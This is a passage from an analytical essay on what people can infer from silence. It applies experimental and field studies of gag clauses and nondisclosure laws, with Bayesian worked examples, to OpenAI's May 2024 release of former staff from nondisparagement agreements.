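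In the first study, 325 participants each read eight dialogues, one for every combination of politician (senior or junior), setting (Parliament or the street) and question topic (success or failure). A separate group of 49 people, who did not see the dialogues, rated how expert, biased and constrained they would expect such politicians to be. Young and colleagues fed these ratings into the network and compared its predictions with the first group's answers. The predictions explained about 98% of the variance in the average answers to the eight dialogues, although averages conceal a lot of disagreement between individuals.

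In the second study, participants read that Keith had said nothing when someone asked whether his colleague Carl had done something wrong, such as embezzling money or faking illness. The scenarios varied whether Keith was Carl's friend or enemy, whether he worked with Carl every day or rarely saw him, and whether the question came up at an official enquiry or a company party. A programming error ended the study early for some participants, at random points, which left 939 answers from 185 people instead of 1,696 from 212.

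As predicted, readers suspected Carl more when Keith kept quiet about him as a friend than as an enemy. But an enemy's silence counted most in Carl's favour when Keith hardly knew him and was at a party, not when Keith knew his work well and was speaking at an enquiry, as predicted. Young and colleagues suggest that participants allowed for loyalty, since even an enemy may not want to get a colleague into trouble, but they have not found a version of the network that includes loyalty and reproduces the results. This matters for AI labs because former employees also have colleagues they may not want to harm.

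### Adding a gag clause to the model

The network does not include gag clauses. Young and colleagues note that it leaves out total bans on speech, and suggest that another node could represent a genuine reason for silence. A simplified version of their model shows the effect of adding such a node.

Suppose someone asks a former employee whether the company has been careless. The employee would like to say yes but will not lie, and has an 80% chance of knowing the answer. An outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has been careless. If it has been careful, the employee will certainly say nothing. If it has been careless, the employee will say nothing only if they don't know, and the chance of that is 20%. Silence therefore lowers the outsider's estimate that the company has been careless from 50% to about 17%.

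Now suppose there is an even chance that a nondisparagement clause prevents the employee from answering yes. The probability of silence from someone at a careless company rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the outsider's estimate falls only from 0.5 to 0.38. If the clause is certain to prevent a yes, the estimate stays at 0.5, because the employee would be silent either way. An outsider who has never heard of the clause still estimates 0.17.

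The clause does not explain the silence of a loyal former employee who would like to say the company has been careful. Only a ban on all comment, or a lawyer's advice to avoid the subject, would explain it.

### When nothing draws attention to the silence

In the studies by Young and colleagues, participants could hardly miss the silence, since each dialogue was about somebody ignoring a question. Other experiments have found people much less alert. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which one player could reveal or withhold information that mattered to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected the receivers to be more credulous, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they had not been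 told, unless they got repeated feedback. Unraveling was therefore much less complete than Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied people who have to notice for themselves that something is missing. Participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed and hid some or all of those on the other side. Participants had to pass a test on these rules before starting, so anyone who guessed high could work out that each missing number was 70 on average.

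In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two low numbers were missing, and counting each as 70 gives the best estimate, 110. The median answer was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and its median answer was 110. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from whether the screen showed a value for the missing numbers.

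Enke scored each answer from 0, for correcting fully for the missing numbers, to 1, for ignoring them completely. The average score was about 0.5. About half of the participants answered consistently enough to show a stable method, and 87% of these corrected either fully or not at all. Nearly 80% of participants gave the right answer when asked directly what the average of the high or the low numbers would be, so most could do the arithmetic. Many ignored missing numbers even when the computer had hidden them at random, so misunderstanding the selection was not the only problem. Enke concludes that many people never thought of the missing numbers.

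A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers that weren't shown lowered the average score from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. Feedback on six practice tasks made no difference, unlike the repeated feedback in Jin and colleagues' game. Outsiders who follow AI labs get hardly any feedback of either kind, because they seldom learn what a silent employee was thinking.

### Too much or too little

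The experiments conflict less than they seem to. People reason fairly well about a silence when somebody points it out, but tend to overlook it otherwise. Most silence from lab staff is never pointed out. When a former employee takes another job and never writes about the old one, nothing alerts the public. Enke's results suggest that many people form their opinion only from the comments they see. If contracts block criticism but allow praise, that opinion will be too favourable.

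A smaller group does notice the silence and argues from it that insiders have few worries. Before May 2024, these people inferred too much because they assumed that former staff could speak freely, and their mistake also favoured the company. None of these experiments involved contracts or AI companies, and the participants had small sums at stake, so the results cannot show how large either error was. They do suggest that the errors mostly favoured the company before the contracts became public.

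The news coverage of May 2024 worked rather like Enke's hint, by telling people that something was missing. His hint helped a lot, but some participants still failed to account for the hidden numbers, even though they already knew how the computer chose which numbers to hide.

### Missing praise

Nondisparagement clauses leave former employees free to praise a company, so an outsider might learn something when one of them says nothing at all. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, a study of how gag clauses affect job seekers. A sophisticated job seeker who finds few good reports about a firm and no bad ones might suspect that contracts are hiding poor conditions. They expect this inference to work only partly, because many employees have no interest in sharing their views and many job seekers do not think so strategically.

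*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) considers a forecaster who may or may not learn whether a colleague agreed with them. If a platform always reports agreement, the forecaster can read silence as disagreement. If it hides agreement and disagreement equally often, the forecaster can learn nothing from silence. Similarly, if every contented former employee praised the company in public, readers could infer that those who said nothing were discontented. In practice, few people publicly praise a former employer.

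The absence of public praise can make a gagged employee's silence a sign of concern, but only a weak one. The gagged employee in the earlier example has a 0.30 probability of being gravely concerned, and criticises the company with probability 0.04 if concerned and 0.002 if not. Suppose also that 10% of unconcerned employees and 2% of concerned ones praise the company in public. The probability of complete silence is then 0.94 for a concerned employee and about 0.90 for an unconcerned one, so silence raises the outsider's estimate that the employee is gravely concerned from 0.30 to 0.31. The same silence from the free employee in that example still lowers the estimate to 0.22.

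Inferring concern from silence is more useful when people normally say something nice. If half of unconcerned employees would praise the company, complete silence from a gagged employee would raise the estimated probability that they are concerned to 0.45. Farewell messages are probably the best example. Ilya Sutskever's message expressed confidence in OpenAI, while Jan Leike's did not, and Leike published his criticisms within days. Readers who inferred concern from the missing praise were right in that case, although some people just write short messages.

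Missing praise is informative only if concerned employees praise the company less often than contented ones. Former staff who hold equity benefit from the company's good reputation, and some may praise it despite their doubts. If 10% of concerned employees did so as well, the estimate after complete silence would be 0.29, the same as if the outsider had ignored praise.

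## Field studies of laws that limit gag clauses

Economists have estimated how much criticism gag clauses prevent in ordinary workplaces by studying three American states that limited the clauses in 2019 and 2020. After the laws took effect, employees there criticised their employers modestly more, mainly over working conditions and misconduct. Such complaints differ considerably from a researcher's doubts about AI safety.

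### How common the agreements are

The usual figures for the use of confidentiality agreements come from two surveys run in 2017 by Payscale, which sells pay data. Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi (2021), in *Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants*, found that about 57% of US workers had definitely or probably signed one, and another 8.5% did not know whether they had. Of the firms, 88% used the agreements, 70.9% with all their staff and 17.3% with some. The researchers weighted the workers' answers to match the national workforce but did not weight the firms' answers. The surveyed firms were much larger than usual. Only about half had fewer than 100 employees, compared with 98% of all US firms.

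Neither survey asked about nondisparagement clauses, so these figures don't show how many workers have promised not to criticise their employer. A confidentiality agreement may have much the same effect in practice. The legal scholars Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman collected employment contracts disclosed in federal trade secret lawsuits. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) report in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that 97% of those contracts covered everything the employer deemed confidential, and 40% made no exceptions, even for information that was already public. But employers who sue over secrets may write stricter contracts than most.

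### The three laws

After the #MeToo movement showed that companies had used gag clauses to hide sexual harassment, several states passed laws limiting them. California, New Jersey and Illinois went furthest. Since January 2019, California has barred employers from requiring staff, as a condition of a job, raise or bonus, to give up the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. The law explicitly covers nondisparagement agreements and applies to agreements signed before it took effect. The New Jersey law (March 2019) and the Illinois law (January 2020) cover only discrimination, harassment and retaliation, and only new agreements. All three states still let employers protect trade secrets but forbid retaliation against people who speak out.

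### What changed on Glassdoor

The main study of these laws is *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026). It uses millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate an employer from one to five stars and describe its "pros" and "cons" in separate boxes.

Comparing the three states directly with the rest of the country could have misled the researchers, because the same states had also introduced harassment training and raised their minimum wages, which could have made jobs better and pushed ratings up. An earlier working paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), explains how they dealt with this. For example, 70% of workers in finance had signed a confidentiality agreement, compared with 41% in construction. A higher minimum wage in California should affect ratings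 in both industries, so subtracting the change in construction from the change in finance removes much of its influence. Finance might also have been getting worse nationwide, so the researchers then subtracted the same difference in states without such a law. They did this for fifteen industries at once.

The laws lowered ratings by an estimated 0.27 stars in an industry where every worker had signed, relative to one where none had. About 60% of workers in the data had signed, so the average effect was 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.16 stars, or roughly 5% of the average rating of 3.5.

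The figures in the 2026 article are slightly larger. The Upjohn Institute, where Aaron Sojourner works, summarised them in *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

| Change after the laws | 2022 working paper | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | down about 5% | down about 6% |
| Mentions of harassment | up 22% | up 24% |
| Length of "cons" text | up 8% | up about 8% |
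| Length of "pros" text | no clear change | no change |
| Advice to management | up 3% | up 6% |

The percentages for harassment look large partly because few reviews mention it. In the working paper's data, 1.9% of reviews did, so a 22% rise means that about four more reviews in every thousand mention harassment.

Employees also became less likely to hide who they were. In the 2022 figures, reviewers who gave one to three stars left out their job title 16% of the time, and the laws cut this by nearly a quarter. People who post harsh reviews normally conceal more about themselves, so the fact that criticism rose while concealment fell suggests that employees had become less afraid.

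Ratings of different firms in the same labour market also spread further apart. The published article attributes most of the fall in ratings to firms that already had low ones, which would mean that gag clauses had inflated the worst employers' ratings the most. This result is less settled than the average effect. In 2022 Sockin and colleagues reported more negative reviews for firms with above-average ratings, and they advised caution about the spread because it had also fluctuated before the laws.

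As a check, the researchers ran 500 simulations that pretended the laws had applied to three randomly chosen states. About 5% of these simulations produced a bigger fall in ratings than the real laws did. The effect of New Jersey's law, the narrowest of the three, was too uncertain on its own to distinguish from zero. The evidence that gag clauses suppress criticism is good, but it comes from only three states.

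### More criticism or worse workplaces

Employees might also have complained more because their jobs had got worse. Sockin and colleagues think this explanation unlikely, though they could not see when the events in a review had happened. Employees can report a bad experience years later, and California's law freed people who had signed gag clauses long before. Employers who can no longer hide misconduct also have more reason to prevent it. The "pros" text is also evidence against the explanation, since employees in worsening jobs would probably have found less to praise.

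Later work on a larger group of states supports their reading. deHaan and colleagues studied 13 states that restricted gag clauses between 2018 and 2020, and found that workplace injuries and safety violations fell afterwards. Total hours worked also fell, which may explain some of the drop in injuries. Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26% after the three laws, although the increase among women was not statistically clear. One would expect both more complaints and fewer injuries if employees had become more willing to speak.

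The limits on gag clauses explain only part of the effect. News articles about nondisclosure agreements peaked in the three states in the year before each law took effect, and some employees may have learned from them that they could speak. When Sockin and colleagues allowed for this coverage, the estimated effect shrank by 20% for ratings and 27% for concealment, so they attribute 20–30% of the change to the news. Ratings in the affected industries had also dipped for a few months after the first reports about the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, well before any of the laws, and then recovered. The new protection against retaliation probably contributed too, but the researchers cannot separate its effect from that of the limits on gag clauses.

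### More negative news, mostly about large firms

Most people hear about companies from the press rather than from Glassdoor reviews, which reach job seekers. Holstead and colleagues counted business-press articles about 2,293 public companies from 2018 to 2021 and compared companies headquartered in the three states with companies elsewhere. After the laws, the affected companies received about 0.24 more articles per quarter, or roughly one more a year, on top of an average of 3.9 per quarter. The extra articles concerned legal issues, crime and corporate social responsibility. Financial news did not change, which makes sense because the laws did not change the protection of business secrets. The share of non-financial articles with a negative tone rose by about one percentage point.

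The increase came from companies with many employees and from those the press already covered heavily. Managers at a large company have more trouble working out who talked to a journalist, and journalists have more people to ask.

Holstead and colleagues also searched the articles for signs that an employee had been a source, including mentions of anonymous sources such as "people familiar with the matter". The number of articles with such signs rose by 0.015 per company per quarter, or about six a year for every hundred companies, which is a small part of the total increase. The count is probably too low, because journalists often do not reveal that an employee helped them, but other causes could also explain some of the extra coverage.

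A contract can also deter journalists, because news organisations that publish accounts from people bound by confidentiality agreements can be sued too. Jeffrey Wigand, a former employee of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, filmed an interview about the health risks of cigarettes for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The company successfully sued him under his confidentiality agreements, and the interview did not air as planned.

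### What job seekers can learn from missing complaints

If gag clauses hide bad employers, job seekers should find it easier to choose an employer once states restrict the clauses. deHaan and colleagues tested this with 50 million job postings, comparing vacancies at the same firm in states with and without a new law. Firms filled vacancies 2.14% faster after the laws, a saving of less than a day on an average of about 38 days. Among neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, the difference was 3.3%. They found no significant effect for remote or highly skilled jobs, and suggest that skilled applicants have other ways to find out what an employer is like.

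Their explanation is that missing complaints become less informative as gag clauses spread, because an employer without complaints may be good or may merely have silenced its staff. An employer that gives up gag clauses gains little by doing so, since applicants usually can't see its contracts. (This is a relative of Dye's theory, in which an audience cannot tell whether a silent person has anything to disclose.)

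The earlier example of a former employee shows this dilution. The outsider first put the probability that the employee had a grave concern at 0.30. Silence lowered it to 0.21 if the employee was free to speak, but only to 0.29 if a clause bound them. If the outsider knows only that 57% of such employees are under a clause, the estimate falls to about 0.26 for every silent employee, whether satisfied or gagged.

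Faster hiring is only indirect evidence for this account. By contrast, Chen, Ma and Zhang, in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, examined more than 50,000 venture-backed startups and found that they hired about 8% fewer women after states weakened gag clauses in harassment cases. The fall was largest among junior women and at small or male-dominated firms. Some employers may respond to losing their gag clauses by avoiding people who might have something to report. If so, a lack of complaints at those firms would partly reflect whom they hired.

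### Why people obey clauses that courts might reject

Courts may refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement so broad that it forbids employees from reporting discrimination. Many people obey such agreements anyway. Sockin and colleagues cite research showing that workers tend to believe their contracts are enforceable even when they are not.

Employees who know that the law limits gag clauses may still not want to test their contracts. Researchers at Stanford's Clayman Institute collected accounts from 23 employees in cases of workplace misconduct and found that the agreements often used vague and very broad language. According to a summary by deHaan and colleagues, employees complied because they feared lawsuits, the loss of severance pay, damage to their reputations and trouble finding another job. Winning in court would not have prevented all of these harms. The sample is small and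 consists of people with serious grievances, so it can explain why some employees stay silent but not how many do.

Some of these fears have a basis. More than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to identify reviewers, though most of the suits failed. One employment lawyer has advised companies to have all new staff sign nondisclosure agreements and to send a stern letter to anyone who later posts a bad review. In other cases, people silence themselves. Pariss Athena, a Black woman who interned at a large technology company, described her experience of racism there on a podcast. She then remembered her nondisclosure agreement and asked the host to take the episode down almost as soon as it came out.

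People may not know about a law meant to free them to speak. Gough, a labour-relations researcher at Penn State, interviewed 28 people in New Jersey for a report posted by a group that campaigns against secrecy agreements. One business owner told him, "This is the first I'm hearing about it." In California, the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) found that survivors of assault and harassment had feared enforcement while under secrecy terms, and that they benefited from the STAND Act, which limited secret settlements. The Center called this benefit a "liberation effect".

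Researchers cannot tell from interviews whether the contract itself changes behaviour, because employers with strict contracts may also frighten their staff in other ways. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) tested a different clause, the noncompete, which forbids work for a competitor. They randomly varied the terms of about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters at two finance firms. Removing the noncompete raised moves between competing employers by 36–52%. The wording of a contract can evidently have a large effect on what people do, at least when they are choosing where to work.

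### From ordinary workplaces to AI labs

The Glassdoor results allow a rough estimate of how much speech the clauses had prevented. The estimate assumes that the 24% rise in mentions of harassment describes an industry in which 60% of workers had signed, as in the working paper's calculations, that the laws freed all of them, and that the other 40% had always spoken freely. On these assumptions, mentions before the laws were 1/1.24, or 81%, of their later level. Workers who had signed must then have spoken at about two-thirds of the rate they would have chosen without the clauses, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.68 ≈ 0.81.

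That effect is much weaker than the one in the example of the former lab employee, where the clause made speaking ten times less likely. If the clause cut the rate of speaking by only a third, an employee with a grave concern would speak with probability 0.27 instead of 0.04. Silence would then lower the outsider's estimate from 0.30 to 0.24, which is closer to the estimate for a free employee than for a bound one.

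The estimate of one-third is too high if news coverage and protection against retaliation produced some of the increase. It is too low if many workers never heard about the laws, or if the laws led more people to post reviews, because the estimate is based on mentions per review.

The deterrent was probably stronger for lab staff. Glassdoor reviewers are anonymous, so they already had some protection before the laws, and Sockin and colleagues expected this to make the laws' effect smaller. A former AI researcher who wants the public to take a warning seriously usually has to sign it, and even an anonymous warning may be easy to trace if only a few people worked on the project. An ordinary employee who breaks a gag clause may lose a job or some severance pay, while some of OpenAI's former staff could have lost equity worth millions of dollars. But highly skilled researchers may find new work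 more easily than most people, and can better afford a lawyer who might tell them the clause is unenforceable.

The subject of the criticism also differs. An employee who reports harassment describes something that happened to them, whereas a researcher who says that a lab tests its models too little makes a judgement that respected colleagues may reject. The researcher may keep quiet out of doubt or courtesy even if no contract forbids speaking. In that case, removing the gag clause would lead to less new criticism than the workplace studies suggest.

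The laws also protected only speech about unlawful conduct, and cutting short a safety test may be legal. The studies of 2019 and 2020 therefore measured what happened when employees became free to report misconduct, and contain no direct evidence on how much lawful criticism the remaining clauses prevented. California's law had been in force for more than five years when OpenAI's exit terms became public, and the company had still asked departing staff to give up lawful criticism. Laws written for AI companies came later.

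## What happened when OpenAI released its former staff

In May 2024, OpenAI released its former staff from a nondisparagement clause that had barred lawful criticism of the company. The release tests the effect of such bans more directly than the state laws do, since those laws protected employees who reported unlawful conduct. It resembles a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes one condition for a group of people, and researchers compare the group's behaviour before and after. If the clause had been the main reason for the silence, former employees should have begun to criticise the company once it was gone.

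Few former employees confirmed publicly in the first weeks that OpenAI had released them, and only three had done so after seven days. Some observers concluded that the company had quietly left most of its former staff under contract. Others thought that nearly everyone was free and had other reasons for saying nothing.

### What the emails promised

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted its promise that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed the General Release. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, recipients compared the rest of the wording of their messages. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reprinted the main comments in June 2024 with the commenters' names.

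The emails differed. William Saunders quoted one in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received one "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". OpenAI told Beth Barnes, the signer who went to METR, that it would release her from those two provisions in the General Release and that it did not intend to enforce them in other documents she had signed.

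| Former employees | What OpenAI did | What remained in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Left after 2019 with standard papers | Emailed them, often to say that it did not intend to enforce the agreement | Whether it could change its mind |
| Left before 2019 | Emailed some, and released others who asked | Whether they could mention the clause |
| Had mutual agreements | Left the agreements in force | Who they were |

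A company that releases former staff from an agreement gives up its right to sue them over it, while a company that only says it doesn't intend to sue keeps that right. Either might reassure someone who kept quiet for fear of a lawsuit, but only a release clearly ends the obligation for someone who kept quiet because they had given their word.

The exception for mutual agreements probably covered few people, but important ones. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist, wrote in the thread that it included Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found that company. Jacob Hilton guessed that it covered the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Outsiders would especially like to know what these people think of OpenAI, but they could not tell from the release whether these people were free to say it.

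For the first weeks after the release, a critic who still held equity also had reason to fear that OpenAI would make it hard to sell. According to a CNBC report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI had limited former employees to selling $2 million of their equity in at least two tender offers, while current employees could sell $10 million. One former employee asked in late May whether the company would ever shut people out of a sale or force them to sell, and had not received an answer when CNBC published. Fortune (2024), covering a later sale, reported that earlier offers had also penalised former employees who joined competitors, and that OpenAI told staff in June that current and former employees could take part equally.

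### The canary proposal

A LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* on 30 May 2024, on behalf of a small group. The group had compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and found more than 500 people who might have signed the exit agreement. The original version counted three who had publicly reported their release, and an update raised this to five.

The group worried most about people who now had a say over other companies' safety. They found at least twelve former employees working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. They named nine people in prominent posts, including Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The group doubted that anyone could evaluate or regulate AI properly while under a legal duty not to criticise a leading lab. They asked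 every former employee not bound by such a duty to say so in a comment.

The list was based on where people had worked, so it could include people who had never signed. Four of the nine soon turned out not to be bound by an agreement. Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot said they had never signed, and Barnes said she had recently been released. The number of signers was therefore probably lower than 500, though nobody knows by how much.

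Hilton, who disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, thought the post exaggerated the danger. He argued that people who set policy or test models usually avoid criticising particular companies because they want to look impartial, and that several of these jobs require them to give up any equity in a lab. He later called his first comment too strong, and added that a signature does more damage the more prominent and credible the signer is. Another commenter imagined an official who writes about OpenAI while holding equity in it. Readers can allow for the equity if she declares it, but not for a promise she isn't allowed to mention.

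The proposal is named after the warrant canary. American intelligence agencies can order a telecommunications company to hand over customers' data and keep the order secret. Some companies therefore post a notice saying they have never received such an order. If one arrives, the company takes the notice down, and attentive readers can guess why. As one commenter explained, the usual legal argument is that the government has much less power to make people lie than to stop them from telling the truth.

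The proposal for OpenAI's former staff works differently, because they had already signed by the time anyone suggested it and had no earlier notice to take down. Instead, if Bob and Joe say that OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous. The legal argument doesn't carry over either. The same commenter thought that a private contract might be able to require speech. If so, a company could make signers of its next agreement say they were free, though a court might refuse to enforce it. The commenter expected the idea to work for the existing agreements, because OpenAI could hardly sue somebody for not volunteering a false claim that they were free.

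### How much silence about a contract reveals

The canary is stronger when more free people would announce their freedom. Suppose an outsider thinks that a former employee is as likely to be bound as free, and that bound people never claim to be free. If 90% of free people would announce it, the other 10% stay silent, as do all the bound people. The probability that a silent person is bound is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.91. If only 10% of free people would announce it, the probability falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 0.53.

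| Share of free people who would announce it | Probability of being bound after silence, starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Someone reading the thread couldn't tell from the number of announcements which row applies. Five confirmations from a list of 500 could mean that OpenAI released all 500 and only 1% mentioned it, or that it released only five or six people and nearly all of them spoke up.

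People named in the post had more reason to answer, and four of the nine did. If all nine were free, the announcement rate was 44%. Three of the four who answered had never signed anything, so an even chance is too high a starting estimate that each of the other five was bound. With a starting probability of 0.20, a person's silence raises it only to 0.31, compared with 0.64 when starting from an even chance.

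One reader turned the question into a small play-money prediction market, Baker's *Which of the names below...* (2024), which let people bet on each of the nine. At one point, when three cases had already been settled as free, traders put the chance for each of the other six at between 59% and 70%. Traders were betting on whether evidence of a person's freedom would reach Baker before the end of the year, so a price of 60% could come from somebody who was almost sure the person was free but doubted that anyone would say so.

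### The dispute over who was free

According to the post, OpenAI probably had not emailed everyone, because so few people had confirmed their release. Piper disagreed in the comments, writing that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had freed them, as did many others. She added that the overwhelming majority of people who got the email had made no immediate public comment.

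Six private reports are better evidence of whether OpenAI released its former staff than the public silence of hundreds of people. If OpenAI had released only half of its former staff, the chance that six people picked at random would all be free is one in 64. If it had released 90%, the chance is about 53%. Piper's contacts were not a random sample, since they had been willing to talk to a journalist about the company. But if OpenAI had wanted to keep some people quiet, it would probably have chosen them. Piper also could not see anything the six had in common that would have let the company release them and few others.

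She also made an argument from silence. She had posted a number for the encrypted messaging app Signal, so anyone OpenAI had not released could have told her anonymously, and nobody had. This argument is stronger than the post's because a private message is less risky than a public comment. It is not conclusive, because sending the message could still have broken the concealment clause and only a short time had passed.

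Piper acknowledged that OpenAI had not reliably emailed people who signed before 2019, so the claim that some people had not received the email was right. In every case she knew of, OpenAI released those who wrote to its human resources department, but people had to know that they could ask.

Hilton, who had received the message himself, gave four reasons why so few people had mentioned it. The first, and the only one to do with the contract, was that some legal ambiguity remained and the company had other ways to retaliate. The second was that some people were taking their time over what to say. The third was that most did not want to be publicly associated with a controversy. The fourth was that most had no wish to disparage their former employer anyway, so the release may not have seemed very important to them.

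Schlatter's reason was the secrecy term, which applied to him until the company gave him permission to mention the agreement. Saunders replied that the email to people who left later said the company did not intend to enforce any of the agreement, presumably including the secrecy term. Schlatter accepted that his worry might not apply to people who had left after 2019. The secrecy term may therefore explain why some early employees did not announce their release, but it probably explains little of the wider silence.

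Someone who replied to Piper conceded that ordinary former employees might well say nothing, but found silence surprising from people in policy and evaluation posts, who should want the public to know that they were free. This is reasonable for that group, whose members are more likely to announce their release, and the mutual agreements could have covered one or two of them. For former staff in general, Piper's account fits the evidence better. The inference from silence required most free people to announce their freedom, and Piper learned from her contacts that most did not.

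### Who spoke after the release

If Piper was right, the experiment did take place, and hundreds of people became free to criticise OpenAI at about the same time. In the earlier example of a single former employee, the clause made speaking ten times less likely. At the same rates, if 30% of 500 former employees were gravely concerned, the release would raise the number of public critics from about 7 to 67. If the clause cut speech by only a third, as the rough estimate from the Glassdoor study suggests, the number would rise from about 45 to 67.

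Nothing on this scale happened in the weeks that followed. Press reports and forum posts from May and June 2024 name at least eight former employees who criticised the company, but the release cannot explain why four of them spoke out. Jan Leike had published his criticisms six days before the release. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign the agreement, and so had Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired that spring, although signing would have brought him equity worth close to $1 million. Gretchen Krueger called for better decision-making, accountability and transparency at the company. The news site The Decoder reported her remarks alongside Hilton's, but *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists her among the people who were not under the agreement.

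The other four, Hilton, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all signed an open letter in June 2024 about the right to warn the public. Saunders is the clearest case of a change, because earlier that year he had said "no comment" when someone asked him about his resignation. Hilton's case is less clear. The Decoder reported that he had left on a positive note and had not planned to criticise OpenAI. After the release, he first wrote about the agreement itself.

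The small number of critics could mean that most former staff were not gravely concerned, or that many were but said nothing. One would expect about ten critics if 25 people were worried and each spoke with probability 0.40, or if 150 were worried and each spoke with probability 0.07. In the second case, a free employee's silence would lower an outsider's estimate of concern only from 0.30 to 0.29, no more than a bound employee's silence did in the original example.

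A proper experiment would compare the freed employees with similar people who had never been under the clause, and a few such people exist. Irving left OpenAI before his "cliff", the date on which a new employee first earns any equity, and never had a nondisparagement agreement. A former colleague pointed out in the thread that Irving had publicly disparaged the company during the crisis of November 2023, when few other former employees spoke up. Along with Kokotajlo, Krueger and Aschenbrenner, he is one of at least four public critics among the eight or so people known never to have been bound.

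Half is a far higher rate of criticism than among the hundreds who may have signed, which suggests that the clause suppressed it, but the comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner turned down a great deal of money to stay free, which people with nothing critical to say rarely do. Outsiders also would not have learned that some of the others were free if those people had not been prominent or spoken up. A former employee who never signed and never said anything would not appear in the count.

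The timing also makes the effect of the release hard to isolate. In the same month, two well-known safety researchers resigned and the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes a staff meeting that followed "a series of controversies". Journalists were looking for former employees to interview and readers were more interested than usual in their views, so some of the criticism after 23 May would probably have appeared without any release. But a few weeks is a short time in which to judge the release's effect. Todor Markov's accusation against Sam Altman, for instance, came almost a year later, in court.

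The former staff who did speak revealed little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the *New York Times* article that accompanied the open letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model in 2023, in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that the remaining agreements might be one reason the charges seemed thin.

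Kokotajlo's case partly supports that explanation. Only his confidentiality agreement still bound him, so he could call the company reckless, and did, but he could not publish the internal records that might have shown it. His public account would have been just as thin if he had no worse examples to offer, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

### What else kept former staff quiet

When the clause was first reported, Fortune called it a key factor behind the silence of OpenAI's staff, although current employees had not signed it. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, said he had been frustrated to hear so little from employees during the crisis of November 2023. He had attributed this mostly to social pressure, but now thought the agreements had been an even bigger factor.

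Barnes, who had signed a nondisparagement agreement, listed the biggest obstacles to speaking openly as confidentiality, the labs' informal power and the wish to stay neutral, but not nondisparagement. She had still felt restricted in sharing honest criticism beyond a few people she trusted, and thought many other researchers had too.

Her examples of informal power range from mild to severe. A lab might become slightly less keen to collaborate with a critic, or might enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them. At the other extreme, it might fire the critic's friends or lie to its staff about the critic's conduct. An evaluator at METR had particular reason to care, since labs decide which outsiders get access to unreleased models. An email releasing former staff from their contracts could not remove these threats, because they were never in the contracts.

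Barnes thought her signature had probably affected her, though not because of the penalties. She wanted a reputation for honoring agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. She had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before, and in 2021 had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of its value. It had never occurred to her that the company could take it back.

Barnes's account is one person's recollection, and people do not always know why they kept quiet. An independent evaluator might also be reluctant to admit, even privately, that money had influenced her. The sale and the pledge make her denial more believable, but they also make her unusual. Hilton signed only to keep his equity, and former employees with most of their savings in the company may have thought about their equity every time they considered posting. The people who felt most constrained are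 the least likely to explain themselves on a public forum.

Some signers may hardly have thought about the clause. Hilton thought a few might never have noticed it in the papers. Another commenter, whom thezvi does not name, imagined that many people who went on to leadership positions were prepared to ignore the contract or had forgotten the clause. If so, the clause can't have caused their silence. Someone objected in reply that the public had no way of knowing this, and should not have to trust the private intentions of a person who breaks promises.

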